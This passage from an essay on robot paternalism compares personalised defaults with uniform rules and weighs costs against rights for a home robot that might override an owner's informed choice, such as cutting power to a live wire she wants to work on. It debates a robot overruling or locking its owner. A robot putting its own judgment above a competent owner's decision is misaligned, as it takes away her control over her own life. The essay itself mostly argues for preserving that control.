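Most owners will leave many settings unchanged, so somebody has to choose the defaults. Porat and Strahilevitz, in *Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data*, propose matching them to the person. A small group of people, called "guinea pigs", would receive plenty of information about the options and time to choose. Everyone else would start with the choices of the guinea pigs they most resemble, and could then change them. A robot's maker could ask a few thousand older people to choose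 settings with an adviser for an afternoon, and use their answers to set its customers' defaults.

In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, Sunstein (2024) makes a similar case for AI "choice engines", which would supply missing information and correct biases that make people harm their future selves. Because people care about different things, he wants the engines to be highly personalised and to leave people largely free to choose.

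The main argument for personalisation is that a uniform default is also a guess about each person's risk tolerance, and usually a worse one than a personalised default. But it may be only slightly worse, because personal characteristics predict attitudes to risk poorly. Matching people by their past behaviour may work better, but it requires collecting more data about them.

Personalisation also makes manipulation easier. Porat and Strahilevitz concede that if a company knows a customer is very cautious, it can overcharge her for reducing her risks, and that this is harder to notice when everyone gets different terms. A robot's maker could show its most frightening warnings to the customers most likely to buy an extra sensor. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) accepts that companies might use choice engines to exploit people's biases, and calls for legal safeguards. Cosmos Institute's *Brave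 New Nudge* replies that the greatest danger of a choice engine is "that it works". Someone who always accepts good recommendations keeps the right to refuse them but may stop making her own decisions.

Another objection is that people would get unequal protection. Suppose a robot warns one owner about her ladder but says nothing to her neighbour, who has the same model, because he resembles people who dislike warnings. If he falls, his family may reasonably ask why it protected him less. The difference is easy to defend if he asked for silence, but much harder if an algorithm inferred that preference from his shopping. Porat and Strahilevitz suggest that some defaults protect such important values that only an explicit waiver should remove them, whatever the statistics predict. A smoke alarm is a good candidate for such a default, and so is the owner's power to overrule her robot, which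 means that no profile should count as her agreement to a lock.

A uniform rule makes blame easier to assign after an accident, because everyone can see what the robot should have done. With personalised settings, the owner, the company and its algorithm may all have contributed. Porat and Strahilevitz propose fixing a customer's terms at the time of purchase, letting her see them and keeping a record. A robot's settings will change over the years, so the record should also show who changed each one and what the robot told the owner at the time. That would help a court decide whether the owner accepted a risk herself or the company accepted it for her.

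These objections are weakest for mild interventions. If the robot overestimates how often someone wants reminders, she can tell it to stop. Porat and Strahilevitz also favour personalised disclosure, in which people see mainly the warnings relevant to them. This could reduce alarm fatigue too. For blocking an action, one rule for everybody seems better. The robot should need either the person's explicit agreement or an emergency that leaves no time to ask.

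### The objection from rights

The four-step rule treats a loss of choice as a cost, so a large enough benefit can always outweigh it. Feinberg would reject the third step, because he thinks the woman's right to decide can't be given a value of $10 or any other sum. In his view, that right determines who makes the decision before anyone compares costs and benefits.

A robot that followed a rights-based rule would often behave in the same way, though for different reasons:

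| Situation | Weighing costs | Respecting rights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary climb, 1 micromort | Leave her alone, because even a warning isn't worth the bother | Leave her alone, because the decision is hers |
| New tablets, 10 micromorts | Pause and ask, because her answer reveals what she prefers | Tell her, pause only to find out whether she knows, then let her go |
| Live wire, 10,000 micromorts | Cut the power, because the benefit is enormous | Cut the power, because she doesn't know about the wire and hasn't chosen that risk |

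The two rules give different answers when someone knowingly takes a large risk. If the stakes are high enough, a robot that weighs costs can nearly always find a reason to doubt that person. Suppose the woman is a retired electrician who says that she knows the wire is live and wants to work on it anyway. The robot puts the probability that she understands the risk at 99%. If it keeps its own estimate of what the bulb is worth, the remaining 1% chance of a mistake makes cutting the power worth about $1,940 (1% of $194,000), far more than the $70 it costs her. It could instead take her word and revise its estimates, but hardly anyone would accept a 1-in-100 chance of death for a light bulb, so it may conclude that she is confused.

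A rights-based robot would warn her and leave the power on. This would respect the electrician who knows what she is doing, but a few people who only seemed to understand the danger would die. Defenders of the cost-weighing rule think the others' freedom doesn't justify those deaths. Defenders of rights answer that a competent adult shouldn't lose control of her own life because other people in her position might be mistaken.

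The rights-based rule also involves uncertainty, since someone must decide how sure the robot has to be that a person understands. If the robot had to be certain, it could overrule almost anyone. Under the Mental Capacity Act's presumption of capacity, or the standard that Lundahl and colleagues set for detaining patients, the robot would instead need a specific reason to doubt the electrician's understanding, such as a confused answer. The size of the risk would justify asking her more carefully, but it wouldn't be evidence that she had failed to understand.
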